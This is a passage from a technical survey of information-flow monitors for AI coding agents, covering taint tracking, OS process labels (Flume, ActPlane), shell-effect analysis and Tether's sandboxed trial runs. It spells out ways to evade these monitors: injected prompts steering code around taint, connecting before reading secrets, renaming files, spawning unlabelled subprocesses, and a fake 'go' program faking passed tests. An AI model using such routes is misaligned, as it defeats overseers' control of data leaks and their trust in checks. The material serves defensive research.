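| TaintDroid (2014), processor benchmark | About 1.2 times |
| TaintDroid (2014), same benchmark with just-in-time compiler | About 1.5 times |
| libdft, archiving, compression and file-copying utilities | 1.14 to 6.03 times |
| libdft, Apache and MySQL servers | 1.25 to 4.83 times |
| libdft, loading web pages in Firefox | 7 to 8 times on average |
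| libdft, JavaScript benchmark in Firefox | About 14 times |

The JavaScript benchmark was so slow partly because Firefox generates machine code as it runs, which interferes with Pin's own rewriting. *Minemu* (Bosman, Slowinska and Bos, 2011) reduced the slowdown for real applications to between 1.5 and 3 times with an emulator designed for tracking. But Kemerlis and colleagues note that Minemu supports only 32-bit, single-threaded programs. A decade later, *Sdft* (2021) still ranked libdft and its 64-bit reimplementation as the leading trackers of this type.

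These slowdowns may be acceptable for many agents. In the libdft tests, waiting for disks and networks hid much of the overhead, and an agent spends a lot of its time waiting for the model. The slowdown would be greater for compiling software and running large test suites.

### When an adversary controls the code

Taint tracking works best when the program itself is not malicious and only its input is. Kemerlis and colleagues used libdft to build a tool that stopped attacks on four programs with known flaws, mostly servers. The attackers could send those programs any data, but they had not written the code the tool tracked.

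*On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* (Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar, 2008) explains why results like this don't carry over to malware. In benign software, few branches happen to reveal much about tagged data, and an attacker can't add more. A malware author, however, can write the program to exploit whatever the tracker ignores. The paper shows that this takes little effort and can move any amount of data without its tag.

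Tracking branches as well would catch some of this but cause false alarms. Their example is a weather program that downloads data and saves it under one file name for text and another for an image. The file name depends on the download, so a tracker that follows branches marks the name as untrusted, although the behaviour is harmless. The developer of an honest program could add an endorsement there. But a user can't rely on endorsements written by a hostile author, and few users could add their own to a compiled program.

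Taint tracking that covers branches must still account for assignments that a program skips. Cavallaro and colleagues conclude that the safe option for a stand-alone program is to treat all its output as untrusted and, once it has read a secret, to treat all its output as secret. A label on the whole process then gives the same result as tags inside the program, with much less overhead.

Malware that shares memory with a trusted program is even harder to contain, because it can alter that program's data and make the program leak a secret. Cavallaro and colleagues studied browser plug-ins, but Python packages also run in the same process as the script that imports them. libdft prevents direct writes to its tag memory, but this does not protect the rest of the program's data.

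Their argument is strongest for compiled programs. In JavaScript, JSFlow handles skipped assignments with the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, which works because the interpreter carries out every operation itself. The older objections apply again once a script calls a compiled extension.

In 2009, Slowinska and Bos raised the further objection that pointer tainting, the machine-code version of the rule that counts the index, produces false alarms and misses attacks. The false alarms can multiply quickly. In an example from Enck and colleagues, a tracker wrongly tags the stack pointer, the register that a program uses to find its local variables, and everything the program reads through that register then becomes tagged too. A tracker in a virtual machine is less prone to this error because it can tell addresses from ordinary numbers.

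*Tainting is not pointless* (2010) replies that many of these objections apply only when pointer tainting is used to analyse malware, and that the technique is still useful against memory-corruption attacks. This doesn't help much with agents, because stopping `summarise.py` from leaking the customer list means tracking private data through code that may be hostile, which is much closer to malware analysis.

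### Mistaken code and injected code

Most scripts that agents write are not malware, so a tracker that catches honest mistakes could still prevent a lot of harm. In TaintDroid's app study, for example, one to-do app sent address-book entries to outside servers, apparently by accident, when a user put a contact's name in a task title. TaintDroid caught this because the app made no attempt to hide it. It would probably also catch a script that pasted customer rows into a report, since that script wouldn't be trying to hide anything either.

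But code can also leak through branches when no one intends it to. A model could write the "Priority: high" version because it seemed useful to the reader. Such leaks are usually small, but a tracker that follows only explicit flows misses them, so it can't guarantee that Policy 1 holds.

Prompt injection weakens the argument further, because it can shape the script as well as the data. An attacker can inject an instruction to write a program that avoids the copy operations that carry taint tags, and the model may comply without recognising the attack. A model that wrote benign code in one session can therefore write hostile code in the next.

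An attacker may not need to influence the model. Kim and colleagues list malicious data injection separately from prompt injection, and one of their examples is a malicious software package. If an agent installs such a package while following a user's legitimate request, an otherwise benign script can run the attacker's code in its own process.

The case for tracking honest mistakes is therefore strongest when the model wrote the script before reading anything untrusted and the script uses only vetted packages. A harness could use byte-level tags for those scripts and apply the stricter rule of Cavallaro and colleagues to all others. That rule would still let the status-only report out.

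### Trackers for agents

Little published work covers taint tracking for agents inside CPython, notebooks or WebAssembly, apart from Stanley and colleagues' trial of existing Python tools. Existing general trackers follow data between JavaScript and WebAssembly, but tests on ordinary programs don't show how well these trackers would handle scripts that a model wrote after reading an attacker's page.

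*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest system for agents, a modified version of Android that replaces private values with placeholders before the agent can read them. A card number, for example, becomes a reference marked as a payment card. The real value stays in a vault, and a trusted component formats it, compares it or sends it to an approved recipient. The system also attaches taint tags to private values and checks them before data leaves. These tags are meant to follow the values through copying, transformation and transfer.

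The placeholders protect data even without taint tracking, because an agent that has only a reference to a card number can't put the number itself in a script. But a command-line program may need the real value, and AOHP can supply it when the program starts. Its protection then depends on how well the system tracks data inside that program. Zhao and colleagues don't give propagation rules for this tracking or explain how tags pass through native code.

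Their security evaluation consists of five checks on a payment app that they built and annotated for the purpose:

- The agent received references instead of account details.
- Ordinary actions needed no extra approval.
- Payments and the sharing of sensitive files required consent.
- The system refused requests outside the declared policy.
- Transaction events arrived with private fields removed and taint tags intact.

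AOHP passed all five checks. Its refusal of undeclared requests is a good sign for graceful degradation, but that test covers requests to an annotated app, not data flows inside an unknown program. Taint tags appear only in the last check, and none of the checks involves hostile code or a script written by an agent. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much the tracking slows the system down.

In the better-known results, which concern usefulness, the same agent achieved an average completion rate of 75.56% on 30 phone tasks on AOHP, compared with 54.44% on standard Android. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to better interfaces for the agent, such as structured screen descriptions and access to notifications. AOHP also includes a sandbox where agents can run their own code, but none of the security checks tests whether tags follow private data into and out of the sandbox.

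## Labels on processes and files in the operating system

For programs that may be hostile, Cavallaro and colleagues recommended one label for the whole process instead of tags on the data inside it. An operating system can apply such a label to a program in any language. A process is one running program with its own memory. To read a file, start another program or use the network, it has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system. From these requests alone, the kernel can maintain a label:

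label(process) = join of the labels of everything the process has read

Everything the process writes gets a label at least as restrictive as the process's own. The kernel treats every output as dependent on every earlier input, so it doesn't have to analyze the program. This covers data that flows through copying, branching or compiled libraries. Most taint trackers miss the flow in the branching version of `summarise.py`, but here its report is labelled secret because the script read `customers.csv`. The output of any harmless script that reads the file is also labelled secret.

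### Asbestos, HiStar and Flume

In earlier operating systems with labels, a security administrator defined the labels and released data. Three research systems let any program create its own category of protected data and decide who may release that data.

Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (2005), give each process two labels. The send label records what the process has been exposed to, and the receive label sets the most it may accept. Process P may send a message to Q only if P's send label is at or below Q's receive label. On delivery, Q's send label rises:

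send(Q) ← send(Q) ⊔ send(P)

A process that creates a category gets the privilege to declassify data in it, and can pass that privilege on. Receiving messages in that category doesn't raise the process's label.

A server that handles many users' data would soon accumulate all their labels and be unable to answer anyone. Asbestos therefore lets one server process keep a separately labelled state for each user. This takes about 1.5 memory pages per user.

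HiStar followed in 2006. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues illustrate it in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* with ClamAV, a virus scanner with more than 40,000 lines of code. The scanner has to read private files and start many helper programs, and a separate program fetches its updates from the network. On HiStar, a 110-line program called `wrap` starts the scanner with a label that only `wrap` can remove. The label prevents the scanner and its helpers from passing anything to the network or the updater. `wrap` removes the label to show the user the scan result. The files stay private even if the scanner misbehaves, as long as `wrap` and the kernel work correctly.

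Flume brought the approach to ordinary Linux. Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007), in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, give each process p a set of secrecy tags S(p) and a set of integrity tags I(p). Without special privileges, p may send data to q only if

S(p) ⊆ S(q) and I(q) ⊆ I(p)

For every tag t, the capability t⁺ lets a process add t to its label, and t⁻ lets it remove t. Suppose the company creates a secrecy tag c for its customer list, gives c⁺ to every process and keeps c⁻ for one small release program. Any script can then add c to its label and read `customers.csv`, but only the release program can export the data.

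Flume assumes that a process could reveal information at any time through a channel Flume can't track, so it never lets a process have both such a channel and secrets the process may not declassify.

To test Flume on real software, Krohn and colleagues ported MoinMoin, a wiki with 91,000 lines of Python, to it. They put the security rules in a module of about 1,000 lines and changed roughly 1,000 lines of the original. The modified wiki was 43% slower at reading pages and 34% slower at writing them. Flume required trusting about 21,500 lines of its own code in addition to Linux itself. Confined programs couldn't use `fork`, the usual Unix call for starting a child process, and had to call a Flume replacement. That would be awkward for an agent, because build tools and many scripts rely on `fork`.

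### Why a process should request its label first

Asbestos raises a process's label automatically when a message arrives. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, show that this leaks information. In their attack, a public process starts one public helper for each bit of a secret. An accomplice with access to the secret sends a message to each helper whose bit is 0, which raises that helper's label to secret. After a fixed wait, the helpers that received nothing are still public and can report a 1, and the public process fills in a 0 for each helper that didn't report. On Asbestos, this could leak kilobits per second.

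The attack is Fenton's skipped assignment with processes in place of variables. HiStar and Flume prevent it by requiring a process to request a higher label before it can read secret data. A helper must make this request to receive any message, and once it has, it can't report to the public process.

Krohn and Tromer prove noninterference for a formal model of Flume in which user programs can do anything the system calls allow. The proof doesn't show that Flume's code follows the model, and the model leaves out the processor, memory and disk, which a program might still use to send information.

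Flume's file rules also stop the two-command leak in which the first script creates `small.flag` only if the company has 1,000 customers or fewer. A process with a secret label can't create a file in a public directory, because the file's name and existence would reveal information. The first script has to create the file in a secret directory, and the second script must take on the secret label before it can check whether the file exists.

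### ActPlane

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) applies process labels to coding agents on Linux. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. Agents and their tools run unmodified.

Each process, file and network endpoint has a 64-bit mask with one bit per label, so joining two sets of labels takes a single bitwise OR. A child process inherits its parent's labels at `fork`. A process picks up a file's labels when it reads or executes the file, and a file picks up the labels of any process that writes to it. Labels also spread between processes and network endpoints at `connect`.

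An ActPlane rule names a source, an operation and one of three effects. `block` refuses the operation before it happens, `kill` ends the process after the operation, and `notify` only sends the agent a message. Only `block` is safe for secrets, because `kill` may take effect after the data has left. According to the documentation for ActPlane's loader, `block` works only if eBPF is among the kernel's active security modules.

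A rule for Policy 1 could look like this:

```
source CUSTOMER = file "**/customers.csv"

rule keep-customers-inside:
  block connect endpoint "*" if CUSTOMER
  because "Customer data must not leave the company."
```

Agents can add rules of their own while they work. ActPlane organises processes into policy domains, each covering a process and everything it starts:

policy(D) = policy(parent of D) + rules added in D

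An agent can add to its policy, but a checker in the kernel rejects any addition that would remove or weaken an inherited rule, or create a label that satisfies an inherited rule's exception. If a person or a separate program loads rules before the agent starts, those rules stay in force even if an attacker takes over the agent. Rules that the agent writes later offer less protection, since a compromised agent could write useless ones.

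### The four scripts under ActPlane

Suppose the agent's own process has not read the customer list. The rule above then treats the four versions of `summarise.py` as follows:

| Version | How the CUSTOMER label spreads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Status-only | It never reaches the script or `report.txt` | The agent can post the report |
| Copying | From `customers.csv` to the script, then to `report.txt`, then to the command that reads the report to post it | The kernel refuses the connection |
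| Branching | The same as for the copying version | The kernel refuses the connection |
| Self-posting | From `customers.csv` to the script | The kernel refuses the connection if the script read the list first |

Nobody has to describe the scripts in advance, and the harmless one is allowed through. This works better than a contract for the whole shell can, because the label depends on which files each run opened.

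But the condition in the last row matters, because a script could connect to the attacker's server first, then read `customers.csv` and send the rows over the open connection. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested ActPlane against 19 security properties in *ContractWarden* and found that it did not check when a program sends data. Their own system, ContractWarden, checks when a program creates a socket, when it connects and each time it sends.

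The rule also needs an exception for the model provider's address, because an agent that read the customer list could otherwise be unable to reach its model. The exception lets customer data reach the provider, which the company would have to accept.

Policy 2 is harder to express with process labels. After the harness reads the partner's web page, every program it starts inherits the page's label, including the one that posts the report to the correct address. A fixed list of permitted addresses, taken from the user's request before the agent starts, would work better. But the agent also must read other sites, and a rule on `connect` can't distinguish reading a page from posting to it.

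### What projects ask their agents to do

Zheng and colleagues chose ActPlane's features after studying the instruction files for agents in 64 popular code repositories. They divided the files into 2,116 statements and classed 64% of them as policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on an action. Language models did most of the classification, and people checked a sample of 100.

Of the 1,361 policies, 17% concerned only reasoning or style, and 38% required inspecting the contents of files. Another 29% depended on a single operation, such as a push to the main branch, and 16% depended on several operations. ActPlane can enforce only the last two groups, which total 607 policies.

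Most of the 16% specify an order of steps, such as "run tests before committing", or require related files to change together. Some concern data flow, such as a rule that data from the `.env` file, which often holds passwords, must not reach the network. The study therefore supports tracking state across operations, but provides less evidence of how many projects need information-flow control.

It also found that 95% of the policies spanning several operations depend on details of the project or task, such as which command runs the tests. This is why ActPlane lets agents write rules. An agent using GPT-5.5 produced rules that compiled for all 607 policies, at about three cents each, though a rule that compiles can still be too broad or too narrow.

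### The test on 190 traces

For the main test, Zheng and colleagues took 38 of the 607 policies and had an agent generate five traces of coding work for each. Two traces complied with the policy and three broke it. One violation used a direct tool call, one moved the forbidden action into a script, and one hid it behind a harmless-looking command. The researchers replayed each trace, let the tested agent continue for up to five steps and had a language model judge the outcome:

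| System | Correct outcomes | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant traces wrongly disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that reviews tool calls | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, with labels at the tool call | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

All the systems did about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane's lead came mainly from the scripts and hidden actions. On hidden actions, the three systems that check tool calls scored close to zero, because the forbidden step happened inside a subprocess.

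This is good evidence that checks at the tool call miss what programs do, but the size of ActPlane's lead should be treated with caution. Zheng and colleagues built both ActPlane and the benchmark. They had another agent write the FIDES policies, and 18 of the 38 rules depend on several operations, often on their order, which FIDES's labels don't represent. The judge was the same model as the tested agent, but a human review of 50 random judgements and those the judge had flagged found no errors. A repeat with a second model gave ActPlane 77.4%.

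The judge also counted a violation as handled if ActPlane reported it and the agent became aware of it, even if the operation had already gone through. The score therefore doesn't measure how often ActPlane prevented violations. Counting these reports makes sense when the agent forgot to run a test, because it can still run it, but a report afterwards comes too late to stop a customer list from leaking.

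The explanations account for much of the result. Without them, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent corrected itself in fewer than a third of those cases. Detection rates are more informative for security. The full system detected 77.2% of violations, while the three systems that check tool calls detected 34% to 40%. Most of ActPlane's misses came from badly translated rules. When the translating agent revised the rules once, using evidence from the missed traces, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure is probably optimistic for new cases, since the revised rules ran on the same traces used to revise them.

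Two other tests of ActPlane used external benchmarks. On 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106 unsafe actions that an unprotected agent completed. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without it. On 21 coding tasks, selected because ActPlane could enforce at least one of their requirements, the score for following the user's request rose by 9.9 points.

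### Overhead

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of replayed agent work and 6.5% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired in any of these runs.

Cui and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns in programs that did little except open and read files. ActPlane slowed these programs by 33% to 61% in a virtual machine and 137% to 179% on a physical computer. ContractWarden slowed them by 12% to 13% and 36% to 62%, respectively. The two sets of results are compatible because most agent work opens files far less often than these benchmarks do. Zheng and colleagues also found that opening a file was much slower with ActPlane, taking 13.4 microseconds with 100 rules and 0.58 without ActPlane.

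### Labels that only grow

Because ActPlane's labels never shrink by default, unrelated work can pick them up. Suppose the copying version of `summarise.py` imports a helper module for the first time. Python saves a compiled file to speed up later imports, and that file gets the CUSTOMER label. When the status-only version imports the same module, it reads the compiled file and picks up the label, so the agent can't post its report. Flume avoids this problem because a file's label never changes. The copying version would fail to write the compiled file into a public folder.

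Label creep in the harness is an even larger problem, because every program that the harness starts inherits its labels. The kernel can't identify which parts of a conversation inside the harness drew on the customer list. *Laminar* (2009) reduced a similar problem in ordinary programs by combining kernel labels with labels on individual objects in memory, but programmers had to mark the data and the code that used it. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentKernel* that agents need a further layer of control because kernels don't observe prompts, memories or plans. A simpler precaution, similar to Asbestos's separate states, is to run each task that handles secrets in its own process and keep the results out of the main conversation.

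AgentLoupe, a tool for tracing agents' actions, limits the spread of labels by starting a new label with each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the tool to trace an attack in which an agent installed a scheduled job that connected to the attacker an hour later. The labels on the job's files led back to the original request, although the agent's process hadn't started the job. The link preserves the history needed for tracing, but in an enforcement system, starting a new label with each prompt would free the agent from restrictions that should still apply.

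Nobody has published an overtainting rate for these agent systems in long sessions. Bao and colleagues list it as an open problem, and Zheng and colleagues wrote no declassification rules because their tasks were too short to need them.

### Clearing labels in a new process

Zheng and colleagues suggest dealing with excess labels by starting a fresh subprocess, which clears the inherited labels. This could undo the protection. Suppose a script has read the customer list and carries the CUSTOMER label. It could start a fresh process and pass it the number of customers as a command-line argument. The new process would hold secret information without a label and could send it anywhere.

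The paper also states that an agent can't declassify inherited safety labels. If that restriction covers fresh subprocesses, the gap affects only the rules that agents set for themselves. Otherwise, any script could escape Policy 1 in two steps. The paper doesn't explain how the two statements fit together, or who may start a process without its parent's labels.

Under Flume's clearer rule, a new process gets its creator's labels unless the creator had the capabilities to change those labels itself, so dropping the customer tag still requires c⁻. ContractWarden never clears a restriction when a process starts a new program, and leaves any release to a trusted mechanism outside the task.

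### Channels and names that the rules miss

ActPlane guarantees that it checks every event that reaches one of its hooks, the points in the kernel where its code runs. It misses data that takes another route. Cui and colleagues found that labels don't spread through Unix-domain sockets, which programs on one computer often use to communicate. A labelled script could therefore pass the customer list to an unlabelled helper, which could send it out. In the workplace test, some of ActPlane's misses were uploads and database changes inside a separate service that its hooks didn't cover. ActPlane gives no warning of these failures, whereas Flume would have treated an unfamiliar channel as a possible leak.

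Cui and colleagues tested both systems on 19 properties derived from ContractWarden's own goals. ActPlane passed 9, with one run per property, and ContractWarden passed all 19, with 30 runs per property. The researchers describe several of ActPlane's other ten results as differences in design. ContractWarden covers only files that someone has listed in advance, and it doesn't cover every kind of communication between processes.

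Rules that match a command by name have a different weakness, because a program's name doesn't determine what it does. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against `git commit` doesn't apply to a custom program that creates the same commit, although ActPlane still observes that program's file writes and connections. If a rule allows commits after `go test` succeeds, an agent might also satisfy it by running a program called `go` that does nothing and reports success.

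The rule for Policy 1 doesn't use command names, but it identifies the customer list by its path. An agent might get around the rule by renaming `customers.csv` before anything reads it, since renaming isn't among the operations that Zheng and colleagues list for their hooks. ContractWarden identifies files by their internal number in the file system, so a renamed file keeps its restriction.

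## Shell commands: predicting their effects and trying them on a disposable copy

ActPlane checks a command's operations as the command runs, so if the kernel refuses the tenth operation, the first nine have already changed real files. A harness could avoid this by predicting what a command will do before starting it, or by running it on a disposable copy of the file system and keeping the changes only if they comply with the policy. Prediction works poorly for commands that start arbitrary programs. Trial runs work better, and Tether, which Google DeepMind and university researchers published in November 2026, combines them with labels on files. Tether can undo changes to local files, but it can't recall a message it has already allowed out.

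### How a shell rewrites a command

A shell such as Bash doesn't run a command exactly as written. It first expands the text, replacing parts of it with values that it looks up or computes. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, list seven mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Text in the command | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Tilde expansion | `~/d` | `/home/u/d` |
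| Parameter expansion | `$v` | `abc`, the current value of the variable `v` |
| Command substitution | `$(uname)` | `Linux`, the output of the program `uname` |
| Arithmetic expansion | `$((i+1))` | `42` |
| Field splitting | `$v` | Two arguments, `a` and `b`, if the value contains a space |
| Pathname expansion | `*.t` | `a.t b.t`, the matching files in the folder |
| Quote removal | `"$v"` | One argument, `a b` |

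A shell command's effects depend on the shell's variables, the files on disk and the output of other programs, which a filter can't determine from the command's text. In *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey for the security company Adversa AI, Ben Simon found that 10 of 11 open-source agents had no dependable safeguard on shell commands, because they had no filter, had one that failed, or relied on a sandbox that users can switch off.

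Expansion can cause serious damage even when nobody intends any. In 2015, a bug in the Linux updater for Steam, a games platform, deleted users' files. The bug comes from two lines with more than 340 others between them:

```sh
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... many more lines ...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line takes the path the user typed to start the updater, removes the file name, moves to the remaining folder and stores its full path. If the user typed `/opt/steam/update.sh`, the variable holds `/opt/steam`, and the last line empties that folder. If the user started `update.sh` from inside its own folder, the path contains no folder name, so the `cd` command fails and the variable stays empty. The last line then deletes everything under `/` the user has permission to delete. The text of the `rm` command is the same in both cases.

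Even a command with nothing to expand, such as `python summarise.py`, can have unpredictable effects, because they depend on the contents of another file.

### Predicting effects from the text

*Executable Formal Semantics for the POSIX Shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2020) gives a precise mathematical definition, called Smoosh, of the shell language in POSIX, the standard that most Unix shells follow to some degree. Smoosh also runs as a working shell, and Greenberg and Blatt compared it with seven others on three test suites. Such a definition can determine how a shell expands a command, given the values of its variables and the state of the disk, but it doesn't cover what Python does after the shell starts it.

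SaSh, Lazarek and colleagues' analyser, goes further by modelling common external commands. It uses symbolic execution, stepping through a script with symbols in place of unknown values and collecting the conditions under which each path is possible. For each command it covers, a person has specified what should be true before the command runs and what will be true if it succeeds or fails. The specification for `rm`, for example, records that its targets no longer exist after it succeeds.

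When SaSh analyzes the Steam updater, it considers both outcomes of `cd`. If `cd` fails, `STEAMROOT` is empty, and SaSh infers from the specification for `rm` that the command may delete everything under `/`. SaSh found this bug in the full 450-line script in 4.8 seconds.

Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh on 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs. SaSh found 115 of them and gave no false warnings about the fixed versions. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that looks for suspicious patterns in a script's text, flagged 42. The one bug SaSh missed depended on what the developer intended, because the script deleted a folder that the user had named.

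These are impressive results for finding bugs, but SaSh's optimistic assumptions would be unsafe in a security monitor. If it has no specification for a command, it assumes that the command has no effects. It analyses `eval`, which runs text as code, only when it can determine the whole text in advance. It treats background commands as if they ran in the foreground, and by default it follows most loops for only three iterations. These choices make sense for finding bugs, because a developer would soon ignore a tool that warned about every unfamiliar command. But without a specification for `summarise.py`, SaSh would treat all four versions as harmless.

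A security monitor could instead assume that an unfamiliar command can do anything. It would then have to refuse most programs that a coding agent writes, the same problem that a worst-case contract for `run_shell` creates.

### Replacing the shell

A harness can get better information by replacing the shell with one that records what its commands do. Strands Agents, an AWS project for building agents, offers one called Strands Shell. It has its own versions of `grep`, `sed`, `curl` and dozens of other commands, and never starts a separate program. The developer lists the folders, internal addresses and credentials the shell may use.

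AWS's Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from October 2026, uses rules about an agent's past actions to decide whether the agent may run a command, run a piece of code or make an API call (Zorz, 2026, *Strands Box*). It combines the Dogwood rule language with a restricted built-in shell. For each command that this shell implements, Box records when the command starts, which files it reads and writes, and when it ends. A rule can therefore depend on whether a command read `customers.csv` and wrote `report.txt`, even if the command's text did not show this.

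Sistla and colleagues, who built Tether, compared the two designs. Box records the destination and size of an upload but not which file the command sent. A rule has to assume that the command sent whatever file it read. As with Dogwood on its own, a rule also has to describe every copy between the secret file and the upload. If there are m kinds of copying action and the rules have to cover chains of up to k copies, the number of patterns is

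m + m² + … + mᵏ

Three kinds of action and chains of up to three copies make 39 patterns, none of which would match a chain of four copies. A single broad rule could forbid uploading any file that the agent wrote after reading the customer list. It would catch longer chains but also block the upload of a status report that the agent had copied from a public template.

Box also loses detail when a command isn't built in, because it runs other permitted programs, such as the archiving tool `tar`, in a separate sandbox and records no file events for them. It would probably treat an ordinary Python interpreter the same way, and so have no record of what `summarise.py` read. The design therefore suits agents that can work with the built-in commands better than agents that have to compile software and run its tests, which need many other commands.

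### Running a command on a disposable copy

Trial runs don't require a special shell or a description of each program. Sistla and colleagues trace the idea of running untrusted programs this way back to at least 2003. Tether takes its file isolation from try, which Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues designed for ordinary Linux commands (*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, 2026).

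The method is called copy-on-write because it copies a file only when a program changes it. The tool try uses OverlayFS, a part of Linux that places an empty, writable layer over the existing files. When a program reads a file, OverlayFS looks in the top layer first and then in the real file system. When the program changes a file, OverlayFS copies it into the top layer and changes the copy. When the program deletes a file, OverlayFS puts a marker in the top layer that hides the original. The program therefore runs as if it had changed the real files, which stay as they were.

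When the program ends, the user can inspect the layer and either commit it, which applies the changes to the real files, or discard it. Committing doesn't run the program again, which matters because a second run could behave differently, for example if a web page had changed.

The isolation adds fairly little overhead. A test program that created no files took 165 milliseconds under try, almost all of it spent setting up and removing the layer. Five scripts that ChatGPT had written to handle thousands of files or a single very large one took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long under try as without it.

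Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to protect against mistakes and accidents, and they explicitly exclude malicious programs that know about `try` and attempt to get around it. Some programs also behave differently under `try` because they appear to run as the administrator and can't switch to another user account. Tether uses the same kind of isolation against an adversary who may control every command the agent issues. It therefore needs further protections and has to assume that no program can break out of the sandbox.

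### How Tether handles a command

Isolate, the part of Tether that runs commands, traces their system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. One command goes as follows:

1. Isolate creates a new file layer and starts the command in it.
2. If the command tries to send something over the network, a local proxy holds the request. Tether checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards the request or drops it.
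3. Isolate translates the system calls into a short sequence of abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that host".
4. A monitor written in the proof language Lean compares each action with the policy and updates the labels.
5. If the policy permits every action, Tether commits the layer. Otherwise, Tether discards it.

For step 3, Isolate keeps a list of the files each process has read. When one process pipes its output to another, the list carries over. If a process writes to a file after reading exactly one other file, Isolate reports a copy. If it has read several, Isolate reports a concatenation. If the process prints something, Isolate reports that the agent has read every file on the list, because the printed text will enter the model's prompt.

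The monitor stores a label T for the agent's context and a label σ(f) for the contents of each file f. It also tracks labels for properties such as a file's size and location, since a file name can carry information too. The main updates are:

| Action | Change to the labels |
|---|---|
| The agent reads file f | T ← T ⊔ σ(f) |
| The agent writes text of its own to f | σ(f) ← σ(f) ⊔ T |
| A command copies f to g | σ(g) ← σ(f) ⊔ the location label of g's folder |
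| A command combines f₁ to fₙ into g | σ(g) ← σ(f₁) ⊔ … ⊔ σ(fₙ) ⊔ the location label of g's folder |
| A command uploads f | No change, but the policy can check T and σ(f) first |

Copying a secret file leaves T unchanged because the model never reads the contents. An agent can therefore still post public reports after backing up the customer list. Hidden variables in FIDES provide a similar benefit, but only for tools with contracts.

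Copying a file also replaces the destination's old label. If a command overwrites a secret report with a public file, the report's label becomes public. ActPlane's labels only grow, so Tether should have less label creep on files that agents reuse. But T never goes down in Tether, so once the model has read a secret, a policy that checks T will restrict the rest of the session.

### The three-command upload example

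Sistla and colleagues illustrate the updates with a company's server inventory, `data/servers.csv`, which has the label Sensitive. The agent may read it but must not send it to an outside site, in this case `api.github.com`. Another file, `scratch/report.txt`, starts out as Public. The policy allows an upload only if

σ(uploaded file) ⊑ Public

where ⊑ means "at most as restrictive as". The agent then issues three commands:

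| Command | Inferred action | Decision | Label of the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `scratch/report.txt` with `curl` | Upload of the report | Allowed, because the report is Public | Public |
| `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt` | Copy from the inventory to the report | Allowed, because nothing leaves the computer | Sensitive ⊔ Public = Sensitive |
| The same `curl` command again | Upload of the report | Refused, because the report is Sensitive | Sensitive |

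The two `curl` commands are identical, so a filter that checks only each command's text cannot allow one and refuse the other. Tether distinguishes them by the label that the copy left on the file.

The same rule applies to longer chains. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report, each step passes on the inventory's label. A status file copied from a public template is labeled Public, so the agent can upload it.

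### The four scripts under Tether

Suppose the policy labels the customer list secret and the partner's web page untrusted. The agent reads the page, so T becomes (public, untrusted). When the model writes `summarise.py`, the script gets the same label.

Python has to read the script to run it, so the script is added to the list of files that the process has read. In the status-only version, the other relevant file on the list is `status.txt`. Under Tether's published rules, the report's label is the join of the two files' labels, (public, untrusted), which is correct. The agent can post the report.

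The copying and branching versions also read `customers.csv`, so their reports become secret, and Tether refuses the later upload. Because the label depends on which files the script read, Tether catches the "Priority: high" line without analysing the branch. In the self-posting version, the proxy holds the request while Tether checks which files the process has read. Tether finds the customer list among them, drops the request and discards the script's other changes. Unlike ActPlane, Tether checks each request, so opening the connection before reading the list doesn't avoid the check.

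All of this depends on someone having labelled the customer list. The policy that Sistla and colleagues used for their tests treats a file that matches no labelling rule as public and trusted. If an employee had saved a copy of the list under a name that no rule matched before the session started, Tether would let the agent upload it. A company can choose a stricter default, but more ordinary work would then need approval.

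Policy 2 again becomes a list of permitted hosts, which the test policy can limit to hosts the task description mentions. As with ActPlane, the list has to include every site the agent needs to read, so an untrusted page could still influence which of these sites receives the report.

### What the proofs cover

The whole policy from the tests has 24 rules, plus many exceptions for particular paths. A mistake in one rule could undermine the others, so Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove properties of the policy as a whole. Each proof has this form:

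for every sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ: running it under the policy never produces a forbidden state

The proofs use induction to cover sequences of permitted actions of any length. If the starting state is acceptable and no permitted action can turn an acceptable state into a forbidden one, then no sequence of permitted actions can reach a forbidden state. A language model drafts each proof and Lean checks it, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false theorem.

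They proved seven such properties for the test policy. One is that secret data stays on the local network and sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the task's own services. Another is that the agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. They also proved general facts about the policy language, for example that adding a permissive rule never overrides an existing refusal.

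These theorems are about abstract actions, so they apply to real commands only if Isolate translates the system calls correctly, and nobody has proved that it does. Linux has many ways to move data from one file to another. If Isolate misses one, the destination file keeps a label that is too permissive, and the monitor applies the verified policy correctly but to the wrong label.

Sistla and colleagues tested this premise with automatically generated cases. A generator chose a sequence of file operations and worked out the correct labels. It then carried out each operation with a randomly chosen Linux mechanism and compared Isolate's labels and decisions with the correct ones.

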